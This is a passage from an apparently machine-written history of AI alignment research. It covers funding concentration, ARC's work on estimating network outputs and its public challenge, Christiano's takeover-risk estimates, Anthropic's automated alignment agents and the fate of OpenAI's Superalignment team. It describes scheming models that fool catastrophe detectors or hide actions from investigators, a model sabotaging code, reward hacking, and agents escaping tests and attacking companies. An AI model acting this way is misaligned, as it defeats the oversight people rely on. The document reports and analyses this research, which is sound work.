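The fall to 56% is uncertain because it depends heavily on two estimates. The bulletin's figure for Longview is double the amount for the first half of 2026, and its figure for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess. If Longview gave only the $177 million it had recorded by June, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme is left out as too broad, the total falls to $1,370 million and Coefficient's share rises to 73%. Adding the Alignment Project's £27 million, about $36 million, to the original total lowers the share by only one percentage point.

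Other problems with the calculation are harder to correct. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and *AI safety funder bulletin* warns of this. Large grants can cover several years, so commitments in 2026 will exceed what the recipients spend that year. The calculation also omits what companies spend on their own alignment teams and what investors put into start-ups. Coefficient probably provides between half and three-quarters of philanthropic money for AI safety, but its share of all spending on alignment is lower, possibly much lower.

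Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists two grants to ARC totalling $1.52 million, about 7.5% of the $20.2 million that ARC received in contributions from 2021 to 2024. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* lists two larger gifts, $1.85 million from Founders Pledge for the evaluations team and $1.5 million from Effective Ventures. Both funders pass on money from other donors, so ARC could depend more on any one donor than these figures suggest.

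FAR.AI's largest recorded gift was $14.4 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, according to Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*. The money cannot be traced further because the trust manages giving accounts for donors and does not have to name them. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $28.7 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. That is $9.6 million a year, more than FAR.AI's total spending in 2024.

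Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. At $35 million a year, Redwood would have twelve times its 2024 budget, and it would struggle to find another donor to replace that money.

### Can one funder steer the research?

A funder this large can influence research without telling anybody what to conclude. Founders know roughly what its staff find promising and may propose that. If the staff underrate an idea, perhaps nobody will start an organisation to pursue it, and critics will have no evidence of what was missed. One mistaken view could affect dozens of groups.

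Some evidence suggests that a donor's preferences matter in this way. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported, including research on whether AI systems could have morally important experiences. The staff had to look elsewhere for money. Good Ventures did not stop funding alignment, but alignment researchers could see how quickly a source of support might disappear.

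The boards also overlap. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, was an officer of both ARC and Redwood. In 2024, Redwood's Shlegeris sat on ARC's board and FAR.AI's Gleave sat on METR's. Christiano was on Redwood's board until June 2023. Few other people in such a young field could have judged the work, but directors who know each other and share a funder may be slow to question an assumption they all hold.

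Coefficient does not answer this worry directly in its account of its 2026 grants, but some of the plans it describes there are relevant. Most of its AI teams cover different subjects and hedge between powerful AI arriving quickly and slowly, while a separate team plans for a fast arrival. Coefficient is looking for founders of new organisations through Project Tailwind, and it wants existing groups to grow now so that they can use money from other donors later. When it changed its name, it said it increasingly worked with donors other than Good Ventures.

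These are good reasons to expect a wider range of projects. Requiring only one extra signature may also help, because a single enthusiastic grant-maker can get an odd proposal through. But the money still comes from one source, as it did for the FTX Future Fund's many regrantors. Only more donors with separate money can fix that, and a new donor who simply follows Coefficient's recommendations would make funding more secure but wouldn't provide a second opinion on what to fund.

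### Money, people or computing power?

In 2026 Coefficient Giving said there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time was the main limit on its own work. The bulletin's figures make this plausible. Coefficient has about 70 people working on AI safety, or $14 million in expected grants per person. Longview has 13, or $27 million per person, and the OpenAI Foundation has two, or $125 million per person. Staff with this much to give away and little time will tend to make large grants to groups they already know.

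EA Funds, which makes small grants, argued in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that early projects need quick funding that allows for failure, and that too few funders and evaluators provide it. The small start-up that turned to an investor after failing to win grants is an example. Coefficient expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones. Its view that people are scarcer than money applies to the groups it wants to support, and those it turned down would probably disagree.

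Established groups' staffing problems are partly about money. ARC paid its president $328,000 in 2024, Redwood paid its chief scientist $315,000, and METR's highest salary was $244,000. These salaries are high for charities, but AI companies can also offer shares that may become worth far more. Coefficient now encourages grantees to raise salaries for this reason. Higher pay could keep some senior researchers in nonprofits, but it can't quickly increase the number of people with ten years of experience.

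How much computing power an organisation needs depends on its research. FAR.AI spent $1.9 million on information technology in 2024, 22% of its budget. ARC spent $111,000, about 2.5% of its budget excluding the transfer to METR. Coefficient encourages larger budgets for computing. These should be enough for many experiments on existing models, but not for a full-scale version of LawZero's Scientist AI.

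Large grants also require good management, and Redwood struggled with its first rapid expansion. It now has a clearer agenda and a better record, but it has to expand again from a much smaller base.

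## 2025–2026: ARC tries to beat random sampling, and Christiano returns

ARC's theorists cost donors little compared with Redwood or FAR.AI, but it was hard to tell whether their work was succeeding because they had no agreed test of when a heuristic estimate was good enough. In 2025 they adopted the standard that an estimate deduced from a model's weights should be at least as accurate as one obtained by running the model on random inputs with the same amount of compute. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a researcher who had first joined as an intern in 2022 wrote that progress was faster than at any time since then, mostly because ARC was working toward this standard.

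### Estimating a catastrophe that nobody has seen

ARC's plan starts with a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of AI models that investigates each output of another model and decides whether it is catastrophic. The developer then searches for kinds of input that make an alarm more likely, while training the model to make alarms less likely. Redwood's injury project worked similarly, but Redwood had to find actual failures to train on. ARC wants to train against an estimate of how often failures would happen, which a developer could have before seeing any. A clever enough model might fool the detector, but ARC treats that as a separate problem.

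Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds in one case in a million. The chance of an alarm is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, so a developer who only ran the model would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. A developer who knew about the three conditions could test each separately, with about three million runs in all. The estimate would be rough, because each condition would hold only once on average in its million runs, and often not at all. About thirty million runs would give a decent estimate, which is still about 30 billion times fewer than 10¹⁸.

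The estimate holds only if the conditions are independent. A scheming model might choose a moment to meet all three at once, and the true chance could then be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The developer therefore needs an explanation of how the parts of the model interact as well as what each part does.

### The matching sampling principle

The *matching sampling principle* (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that deduction never has to do worse than sampling. Take a network M and split its input into c, which fixes the question, and x, which varies at random. The aim is to estimate M's average output over x. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimating program G. For every setting of the weights there is also an explanation π, at most a constant factor larger than the weights themselves, such that for any tolerance ε:

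1. G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. On average over random choices of c, G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. G is mechanistic.

Random sampling already meets the first two conditions. If ε is 0.01, it uses 10,000 runs. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the variance is 0.25 and the typical error is √(0.25/10,000), or half a percentage point. G has to match that accuracy in about the same time. The question c varies because π could contain the answer to a single question, but a short explanation can't contain the answers to every possible c.

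The third condition has no formal definition. Loosely, ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it works out a network's average output from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs resemble the checked ones. Suppose a network M takes n-bit inputs, and there is a simple argument for estimating its average output as 0. If M then returns 1 on all of 100 inputs tried, sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ (about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs), because nothing yet connects those 100 inputs to the rest, for which its estimate is still 0.

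Sampling is almost certainly right here, but a scheming model relies on people judging unseen cases by how it behaves in tests. A mechanistic estimator never does this. If M does always return 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation why, and the estimator may output 1 once it has that explanation.

ARC believes the conjecture because it thinks a surprising average must come from somewhere. For example, a simple argument might give an average output of 0.5 for a circuit with 100-bit inputs when the true average is about 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. The circuit may use some inputs more than once, which creates correlations. The explanation can then identify these, and G can correct its estimate without running the circuit. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing then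 explains the 49%, but the explanation can identify the ten bits, and G can check every combination.

Matching sampling would not solve the catastrophe problem, however. In the example with three conditions, the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸. With computing time for 10,000 runs, the principle allows a typical error of about 10⁻¹¹, so a program that always answered zero would satisfy it. ARC expects that an estimator that always at least matches sampling will beat it easily on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. The safety plan relies on this expectation, which does not follow from the principle.

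A good explanation is also useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a "train and explain" version of the principle. According to this version, every training method has a matching explaining method that is about as expensive to run and builds up the explanation step by step as training proceeds. Running both could double the cost of training a model. ARC considers that a small expense for avoiding catastrophe, though a developer in a close race may not agree.

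ARC has a second reason to watch training. As its work on backdoors had suggested, scrambling can hide what a program does from anyone who studies only the finished code. Someone who had followed a network's training could have recorded each piece of structure as it appeared. In a 2026 overview of the research, Michael Winer of ARC gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned without studying human games. The rules of the games, the learning method and a random seed are enough to specify the network. That description is very short, but using it means training AlphaZero again, so ARC is looking for longer descriptions that take less time to use.

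### Random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple design in which every neuron in one layer feeds into every neuron in the next. They gave the networks random weights and estimated the average of each output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

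They used cumulant propagation, ARC's 2022 extension of covariance propagation. First-order *cumulants* are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve.

As in covariance propagation, the program works through the network layer by layer. It can calculate the effect of the weighted sums exactly, but the rule each neuron then applies mixes cumulants of all orders, so the program approximates the result and ignores cumulants above some order K.

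This works because most high-order relationships between neurons become weak in a wide random network. As the number of neurons in each layer, n, grows, the squared error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. If n is 256, raising K from 2 to 3 should therefore make the squared error about 256 times smaller, apart from constant factors, but it also requires tracking 256³, or about 17 million, third-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store them that makes the calculation about n times faster.

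A neuron's relationship with itself, however, does not weaken with width, so the researchers had to calculate the terms describing it separately and more carefully. When they left out this correction and a smaller one, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

Wu and colleagues proved that their method needs time proportional to n/ε² to reach a squared error of ε², whereas sampling needs n²/ε². A wide enough network therefore guarantees a win over sampling. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough ε and neurons that apply polynomial rules, though the researchers think it extends to the rules that real networks use. In experiments with ordinary neurons and 256 of them per layer, they compared the method with sampling at the same number of arithmetic operations:

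| Hidden layers | Best versions of ARC's method compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The advantage is in arithmetic operations. ARC's code spends most of its actual running time on minor steps that nobody has yet optimised.

The result on rare events matters more for safety. The researchers changed the last layer so that each output was 1 only if a value exceeded a threshold, and estimated how often this happened. They allowed each method about as much computing as 5,695 sampled runs. With that much, sampling is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than about one in 5,700. ARC's method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, around one in 570,000, and beat every other method they tried until the probabilities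 were nearly 10,000 times smaller. This is progress, although on a much easier kind of network, since ARC's 2024 study of small language models, in which the methods closest to its theory lost to direct searches for bad inputs.

Wu and colleagues also trained a tiny network by adjusting its weights to lower the estimated error, without showing it any examples. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training for the same amount of computing. One likely reason is that the method's guarantees hold only for random weights, and the weights stop being random as soon as training begins. Gradient descent selects weights that work together, which can create the high-order relationships that the method ignores. The researchers suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but they have not yet shown how to do this.

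### Tiny trained networks and a public contest

ARC had already shown how hard trained networks are. In January 2026 it released a collection of very small ones, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, that perform exact tasks. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three that look for the second-largest number in a list:

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully |
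| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

For the network with 10 weights, ARC worked out by hand how the output depends on the two inputs and deduced the error rate in a few steps. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well. The analysis also showed how to build a perfect version, which subtracts one input from the other and checks the sign.

The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden neurons. ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. For example, one keeps track of the largest number so far, and others find the largest number when one position is left out. The researchers used this idea to build their own network with 99% accuracy. Many interpretability researchers would call that a good explanation. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not untangle. Although the original network is more than two billion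 times smaller than a model with a trillion weights, ARC could not turn its partial understanding into an estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling. It said that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

Despite this, ARC returned to random networks. Christiano argued that all the untidy detail of a random network is still there after training, and that researchers who can't handle it will never know whether it hides something important. If good methods for random networks don't exist, he would prefer to find out soon and give up on the project. Starting with random networks is sensible, but success there is weak evidence of success at the harder step that follows.

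In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs research competitions, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants write a program that reads a random network's weights and estimates its average outputs within a computing budget. They can use any method, including sampling, though ARC said it strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling. ARC also encouraged entrants to get help from language models. The prizes came to more than $150,000, according to *predicting a network without running*, an account by an entrant, jamesrahenry.

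The two main phases used differently shaped networks, and this turned out to matter. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. With K = 3, this gives:

| Networks | L/n | (L/n)³ |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's paper, 4 layers of 256 neurons | 1/64 | 1 in 262,144 |
| Challenge, Phase 1, 32 layers of 256 neurons | 1/8 | 1 in 512 |
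| Challenge, Phase 2, 16 layers of 1,024 neurons | 1/64 | 1 in 262,144 |

The formula omits an unknown constant, but it suggests Phase 1 should have been very hard for ARC's method and Phase 2 much easier.

The entries that people have described fit this. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a Phase 1 entry that ran each network on a fixed, evenly spread set of inputs. Its reported squared error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary sampling. An entrant who didn't run the networks on any inputs reported an error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ in *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, about 60 times skye_nygaard's. This is some evidence against ARC's expectation for deep networks, though two entries can't show what the best possible method would be.

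For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks four times as wide and half as deep (*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). While that phase was open, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* ranking around tenth with a version of ARC's third-order method, which shows the method was competitive on these networks, though not necessarily the best. Submissions closed on 17 October. AIcrowd decides the prizes by running each team's chosen program on new networks, so the public leaderboard doesn't determine who won. ARC had not posted any results on its blog by 12 November.

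### What ARC still lacks

In his overview, Winer acknowledged that much of the plan did not exist yet. Finding structure in a trained network is one of the oldest parts of ARC's agenda, but he wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of it. The best current guess is that structure should take the form of a compressed description, as with AlphaZero. He thought good toy examples would be a big step forward, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

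Real data present another difficulty, because ARC's estimators need a mathematical description of the inputs. That description is easy to write for bell-curve noise but impossible for the questions people ask a chatbot, since nobody can deduce, for example, how often users want help with homework. Winer would allow ordinary sampling of the inputs, because nothing has shaped the outside world to fool people, as training may have shaped a model's weights. A program could learn the pattern of the inputs from examples and then deduce how the model behaves on that pattern.

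That distinction is reasonable for most data. It is less reliable when other AI models wrote some of the data, because Truthful AI's experiment with owls and number sequences showed that a model's output can carry traits that nobody sees. ARC had spent very little time on real data, but Winer thought the problem had recently become a series of definite technical questions.

The plan also needs a definition of good behaviour to train towards, which Winer considered the most neglected part. He favours an AI that helps users according to their present preferences and leaves hard questions to their later judgement. The AI must then make changes that the user would eventually judge to be improvements, without influencing the user to reach that judgement. This is the same problem as the vault, except that the AI could manipulate the user's opinion instead of the camera.

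Mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's main hope in 2022, is now optional. Winer wrote that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and suspected that nobody else at ARC could either. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the method aside until it can explain why models perform well.

### Christiano's bet

Christiano returned in August 2026 as executive director, and Hilton stayed as vice-president of research. Christiano planned to spend most of his next six months on ARC's agenda. He continued to work one day a week for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in September he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board.

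In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explained why he had chosen a theoretical project over more urgent work. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Most current research tries to influence what models learn from training, to prevent harm by monitoring and controlling them, or to detect misalignment. Christiano thinks this research is valuable but fears that much of it could fail at the same time. Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the training. People might become unable to recognise a malicious action even when another AI points it out. And detecting misalignment is of limited use if developers can't fix it.

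He thinks slowing AI down would then gain months or years, but probably less than four years. He expects that period to be chaotic, with too few people to develop a new approach from scratch. He also doubts that researchers would learn much by waiting to see how current methods fail. A model that tries to hack into Hugging Face for reward and one that tries to take over the US government could be doing the same thing at different levels of ability. He therefore wants work on a backup plan to start before anyone needs it.

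ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. One is the no-coincidence principle, which Christiano thinks is very likely to hold, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain surprising results eventually. The other is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon it explains. People find and explain patterns in mathematics by hand. Gradient descent finds far more complicated patterns in neural networks, so perhaps a similar search could explain those too. Christiano gave this less than a 50% chance.

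He estimated a roughly 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals, which include finding explanations of trained models automatically and handling real data, before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. Overall, he thought a few years of ARC's work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. That is one chance in 250 of preventing a takeover, which would be a large effect for a small organisation if the estimate is roughly right. He also thought that if ARC is going to fail, there was a significant chance it would find out within 6 to 12 months.

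The sharpest reply came from a reader who thought the 20–30% figure far too optimistic. The reader argued that models already fail to do what people intend, and that most of what developers call alignment is more reinforcement learning with adjusted rewards. The reader added that developers had supervised their agents so poorly that they took weeks to notice attacks on outside companies, and questioned whether there were any existing methods to scale up.

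Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Existing models can't take over, and he thought developers could push existing methods much harder than they do. He described this as one of the main arguments against working at ARC, because methods that would work might still fail if developers apply them badly, and improving how they do so may be a better use of most researchers' time. Given his own numbers, this seems right for most of the field, though a small group could still prepare for the other 20–30%.

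Another reader doubted that anyone can find alignment inside a model. Whether an employee has done what a manager wanted depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager misunderstood, the effects on other people and much else outside the employee's head. Similarly, a complete account of a model's computation would show what the model does, but not whether it serves anyone's purposes.

In the same discussion, Christiano said he doesn't expect an estimator ever to report that a model is "trying" to take over. Instead, a developer could ask for the probability that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong, which should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins. The estimated chance that a chess program will win should likewise fall in games where the program has stopped trying. If a model could hide its actions even from investigators, the developer might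 ask what they would find after shutting down every AI and examining everything. Christiano called this approach far from bulletproof. He said ARC will eventually have to define what it cares about in terms of causes, such as the diamond that produces the picture on the camera, and he has only partial ideas about how to do that.

This is a fair answer for disasters that people would agree on once they saw them, the ones ARC most wants to prevent. It does not help much with questions like the manager's, where well-informed people could examine everything and still disagree.

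Another reader pointed out that a good method could also carry a risk, because short explanations of how an AI does something could help people build AI that does it more cheaply. Wu and colleagues hope that mechanistic estimates will make some kinds of training much more efficient, so ARC may eventually face the question about publishing that Leahy raised at Conjecture.

ARC planned to grow quickly after Christiano's return. It advertised for a chief of staff and for an engineer to automate as much of its research as possible using language models, and expected to hire more researchers within months. The UK government's Alignment Project had helped fund the paper on random networks. In mid-November, Winer's overview was still the newest post on ARC's blog. Christiano's window of 6 to 12 months runs from February to August 2027. He has said that explaining the AlgZoo networks before then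 would be "a huge milestone". ARC is prepared to abandon any method whose compute needs grow faster than those of training.

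## Should alignment research sit outside the companies that build AI?

Since September 2026, Christiano has had ties to all three kinds of institution where people do alignment research. He founded the nonprofit ARC and returned in August as its executive director, sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, and advises the US government. People in all three kinds of institution have argued that theirs is the right place for alignment research.

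### The three cases

Yoshua Bengio argues for working outside these companies. He set up LawZero as a nonprofit because he thinks the prospect of quick profits keeps the leading companies building agents. An outside group can spend years on a different kind of system, or on a plan as uncertain as ARC's. A company with a model to release in three months has little reason to fund such work. Outsiders can also publish findings that a developer would rather keep quiet.

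Jan Leike chose to keep working inside an AI company even after one had let him down. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he joined Anthropic rather than starting a nonprofit. Arb Research lists him as head of a team there on scalable alignment, meaning methods that keep working as models become more capable. The case for working inside is partly about access, since new failures tend to appear first in the newest models, and only the developers can study those at every stage of training. A remedy also does little good until somebody uses it in a training run, and a researcher at the company can get that done by persuading colleagues instead of having to persuade the company from outside.

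In October 2023, shortly before setting up Britain's AI Safety Institute, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that companies should not judge their own work and that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. A government can pass a law that forces a developer to admit inspectors, and it doesn't depend on donors or customers.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provided some good evidence for doing alignment research inside AI companies. It reports on a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme that tested whether AI agents can find a training method that reduces a known fault, a common kind of alignment research.

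They chose ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each fault, they picked a small open model that had it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and got back a score. It then tried again, with access to what the other four had learned.

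The score came from three to five public tests for each fault. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that is honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test, so a method that made no progress on even one test scored zero overall. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test that no agent had seen.

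For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average the agents overtook the humans after 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents did so constantly. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and kept the model's general abilities intact, which a second attempt might have fixed. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per fault. If only luck separated the scores, the best of 150 would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about one.

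The check on general abilities was also loose, and would usually catch only a drop of more than 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions for all ten faults, by about 10 to 12 points in half the cases.

Most of this work did not need a company. The models were small and open, and running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost just under $1,000, plus chip rental. A nonprofit could have paid for that. The last experiment did need a company, because it used an unfinished version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The researchers gave this model to Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly less capable, and let Sonnet 5 write training data for 60 hours. The best of more than 50 attempts brought the unfinished model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%.

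Outsiders rarely get to experiment on an unfinished frontier model, so this supports the case for doing alignment research inside the companies. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing its score on the same audit that produced the 65%, and the finished model may be better in ways the audit doesn't measure.

The method also works only for faults that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues name eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's original problem, as an example of work too hard to supervise this way. Someone also has to discover a fault before an agent can reduce it, and Truthful AI found emergent misalignment by accident. If agents take over the routine repairs, more of the work that needs people will be finding new faults and working on the ones nobody can measure. Outside groups can do a good deal of both.

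### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that its Superalignment team, under Sutskever and Leike, would try to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. This was part of a plan to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems within four years. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never come close to receiving its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests.

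This is the strongest evidence against relying on inside teams, because computing power is one of the main things such a team is supposed to have. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it was keeping the promise or enforce it. The promise was also loosely worded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI held in mid-2023, spread over four years, so the company could argue that most of it was not yet due.

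OpenAI moved the Superalignment team's work into other teams and has continued to publish alignment research, including its study of scheming with Apollo. In 2025, Arb Research found several safety teams at OpenAI, but no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda. It estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large developers.

The plan survived because the researchers took it with them. Kirchner, one of the three researchers behind Anthropic's study, had worked on the Superalignment team. Closing a team therefore doesn't necessarily end its research, though these researchers needed a second company that wanted them. Universities close research groups too, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute.

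### Which outside work have developers used?

Outside research can usually make AI safer only if developers use it. Their record of using work from the groups in this history is uneven.

| Outside work | What developers did with it | Did the group need special access? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's scaling policies | At least eight companies published policies of this kind | No |
| Redwood's work on using misaligned AI safely | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now work on the same problem | No |
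| Truthful AI's emergent misalignment | OpenAI and Anthropic ran follow-up studies, and Anthropic trains Claude with a related remedy | No, only OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service |
| Apollo's tests for covert actions | OpenAI used them to judge its own training | Yes |
| Timaeus's λ | No known use in a released model | No |
| ARC's heuristic arguments | No known use in a released model | No |

AI developers have adopted outside research on current models that their own staff could replicate, but not the long-term theoretical work that is supposed to be the main reason for working outside the companies. It is too early to call that work a failure, since such theory can take many years. But the results that support outside research so far come from experimental work, which is closest to what the companies already do.

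Adoption is also a biased test, because a developer will readily use a method that makes its product behave better but has less reason to welcome evidence that it should slow down. METR's report on how fast Anthropic was accelerating was mainly useful to people outside Anthropic. Teams inside companies do publish unwelcome results. Google DeepMind's researchers reported that their own work on autoencoders had disappointed them, and Anthropic's described a model that sabotaged code. But neither result gave the company a reason to delay a release, and the difference between inside and outside research should appear in results that do.

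Company papers get more attention than university papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares generative AI papers from both groups between 2020 and March 2025. After adjusting for topic, a company paper had about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with 1–2% or less for a university paper. Better research may explain part of this gap, but part of it is surely because people want to read about models they use.

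### Can governments compel access?

So far governments have mostly relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. The British and American institutes have tested frontier models by agreement with the developers, who could withdraw. Arb Research lists two sets of legal obligations on large developers, the European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it gives inspectors no right to examine a model. The EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model itself. Using such powers requires staff who can tell whether a model is scheming, and METR and Anthropic want to hire the same few people.

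Government bodies are not fully independent either. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025 as their governments' priorities changed. A public fund may also have a developer among its donors, as Britain's Alignment Project does. The British government's clearest contribution to alignment research, as opposed to testing, has been funding for outside researchers, including ARC's theorists.

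### One community or three?

The three cases assume that companies, nonprofits and governments are separate enough to check one another, but staff often move between them. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute before leading the new nonprofit Resolution. Sam Marks, who won the largest award in the first round of ARC's ELK contest, is now at Anthropic, as is Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy while an officer of ARC and Redwood. Most of the nonprofits also share one large funder, and developers decide how much outside evaluators may see.

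Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues argue in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that these people form a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The researchers, then mostly at Princeton, studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions such as ARC's. Ahmed said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that they had begun by looking at the FTX Future Fund to see who does this work.

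They found that people interested in effective altruism, in existential risk and in the welfare of distant generations had merged into one network. Newcomers often came from computing, mathematics, physics or philosophy and read the same few books. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. Members then took their ideas into jobs across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

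If this is right, moving a researcher from Anthropic to METR changes who pays them but perhaps not their assumptions. Some of the evidence from alignment groups fits this view. ARC's contest entries converged on ideas it had already considered, and the same people sit on several boards. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, that by building their own intellectual ecosystem these researchers left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

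Ahmed and colleagues' paper has drawn few replies. A reader on LessWrong, a forum popular with the community the paper studies, said the introduction describes a lot of activity without making the main finding clear. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts their description of the community and agrees that there is a danger of everyone thinking alike, but objects that they set no minimum standard for good research. It proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials and disclose attempts to break their own results, so that outsiders could challenge them. The code would help with work like Redwood's or Truthful AI's, but it would be much harder to apply to Safe Superintelligence, or to anyone who thinks that publishing a method might speed up dangerous AI.

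Describing the community sociologically also doesn't show whether its beliefs are true. In the podcast, Ahmed called its fears speculative. Since then, agents have broken out of tests and attacked real companies, which makes the larger fears harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove them right. The community can also correct itself when it measures things, as METR's evaluators did when Anthropic's speed-up surprised them.

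Peer-reviewed research looks quite different from the forums. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that three subjects accounted for 72% of them:

| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |

Catastrophic risk, the usual public argument for the field, was almost absent from the papers. This may be partly because the count included only peer-reviewed papers, while groups such as ARC publish much of their work on their own sites and on forums. Only 0.8% of the papers drew on evidence from systems in actual use. Companies have far more of this evidence than anyone else, but published research has hardly begun to show this advantage of working inside them.

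### How many people work on it?

Ahmed has since said, in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that about a fifth of the people on Time magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential in AI come from AI safety. That would be a large share for such a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, at 67 active organisations, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its author's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

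These numbers are rough, since the author described them as intuitive guesses based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work. The analysis also gives a growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff, which is less reliable than the totals because it is calculated as if every organisation had always been its present size. DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers when it was founded in 2010. This makes the early counts too high and the growth rate too low.

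Several readers thought the total was too low. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author kept revising the totals for past years upwards, and calculated that the current one might need to rise by 50–100%, to between 900 and 1,200 technical staff.

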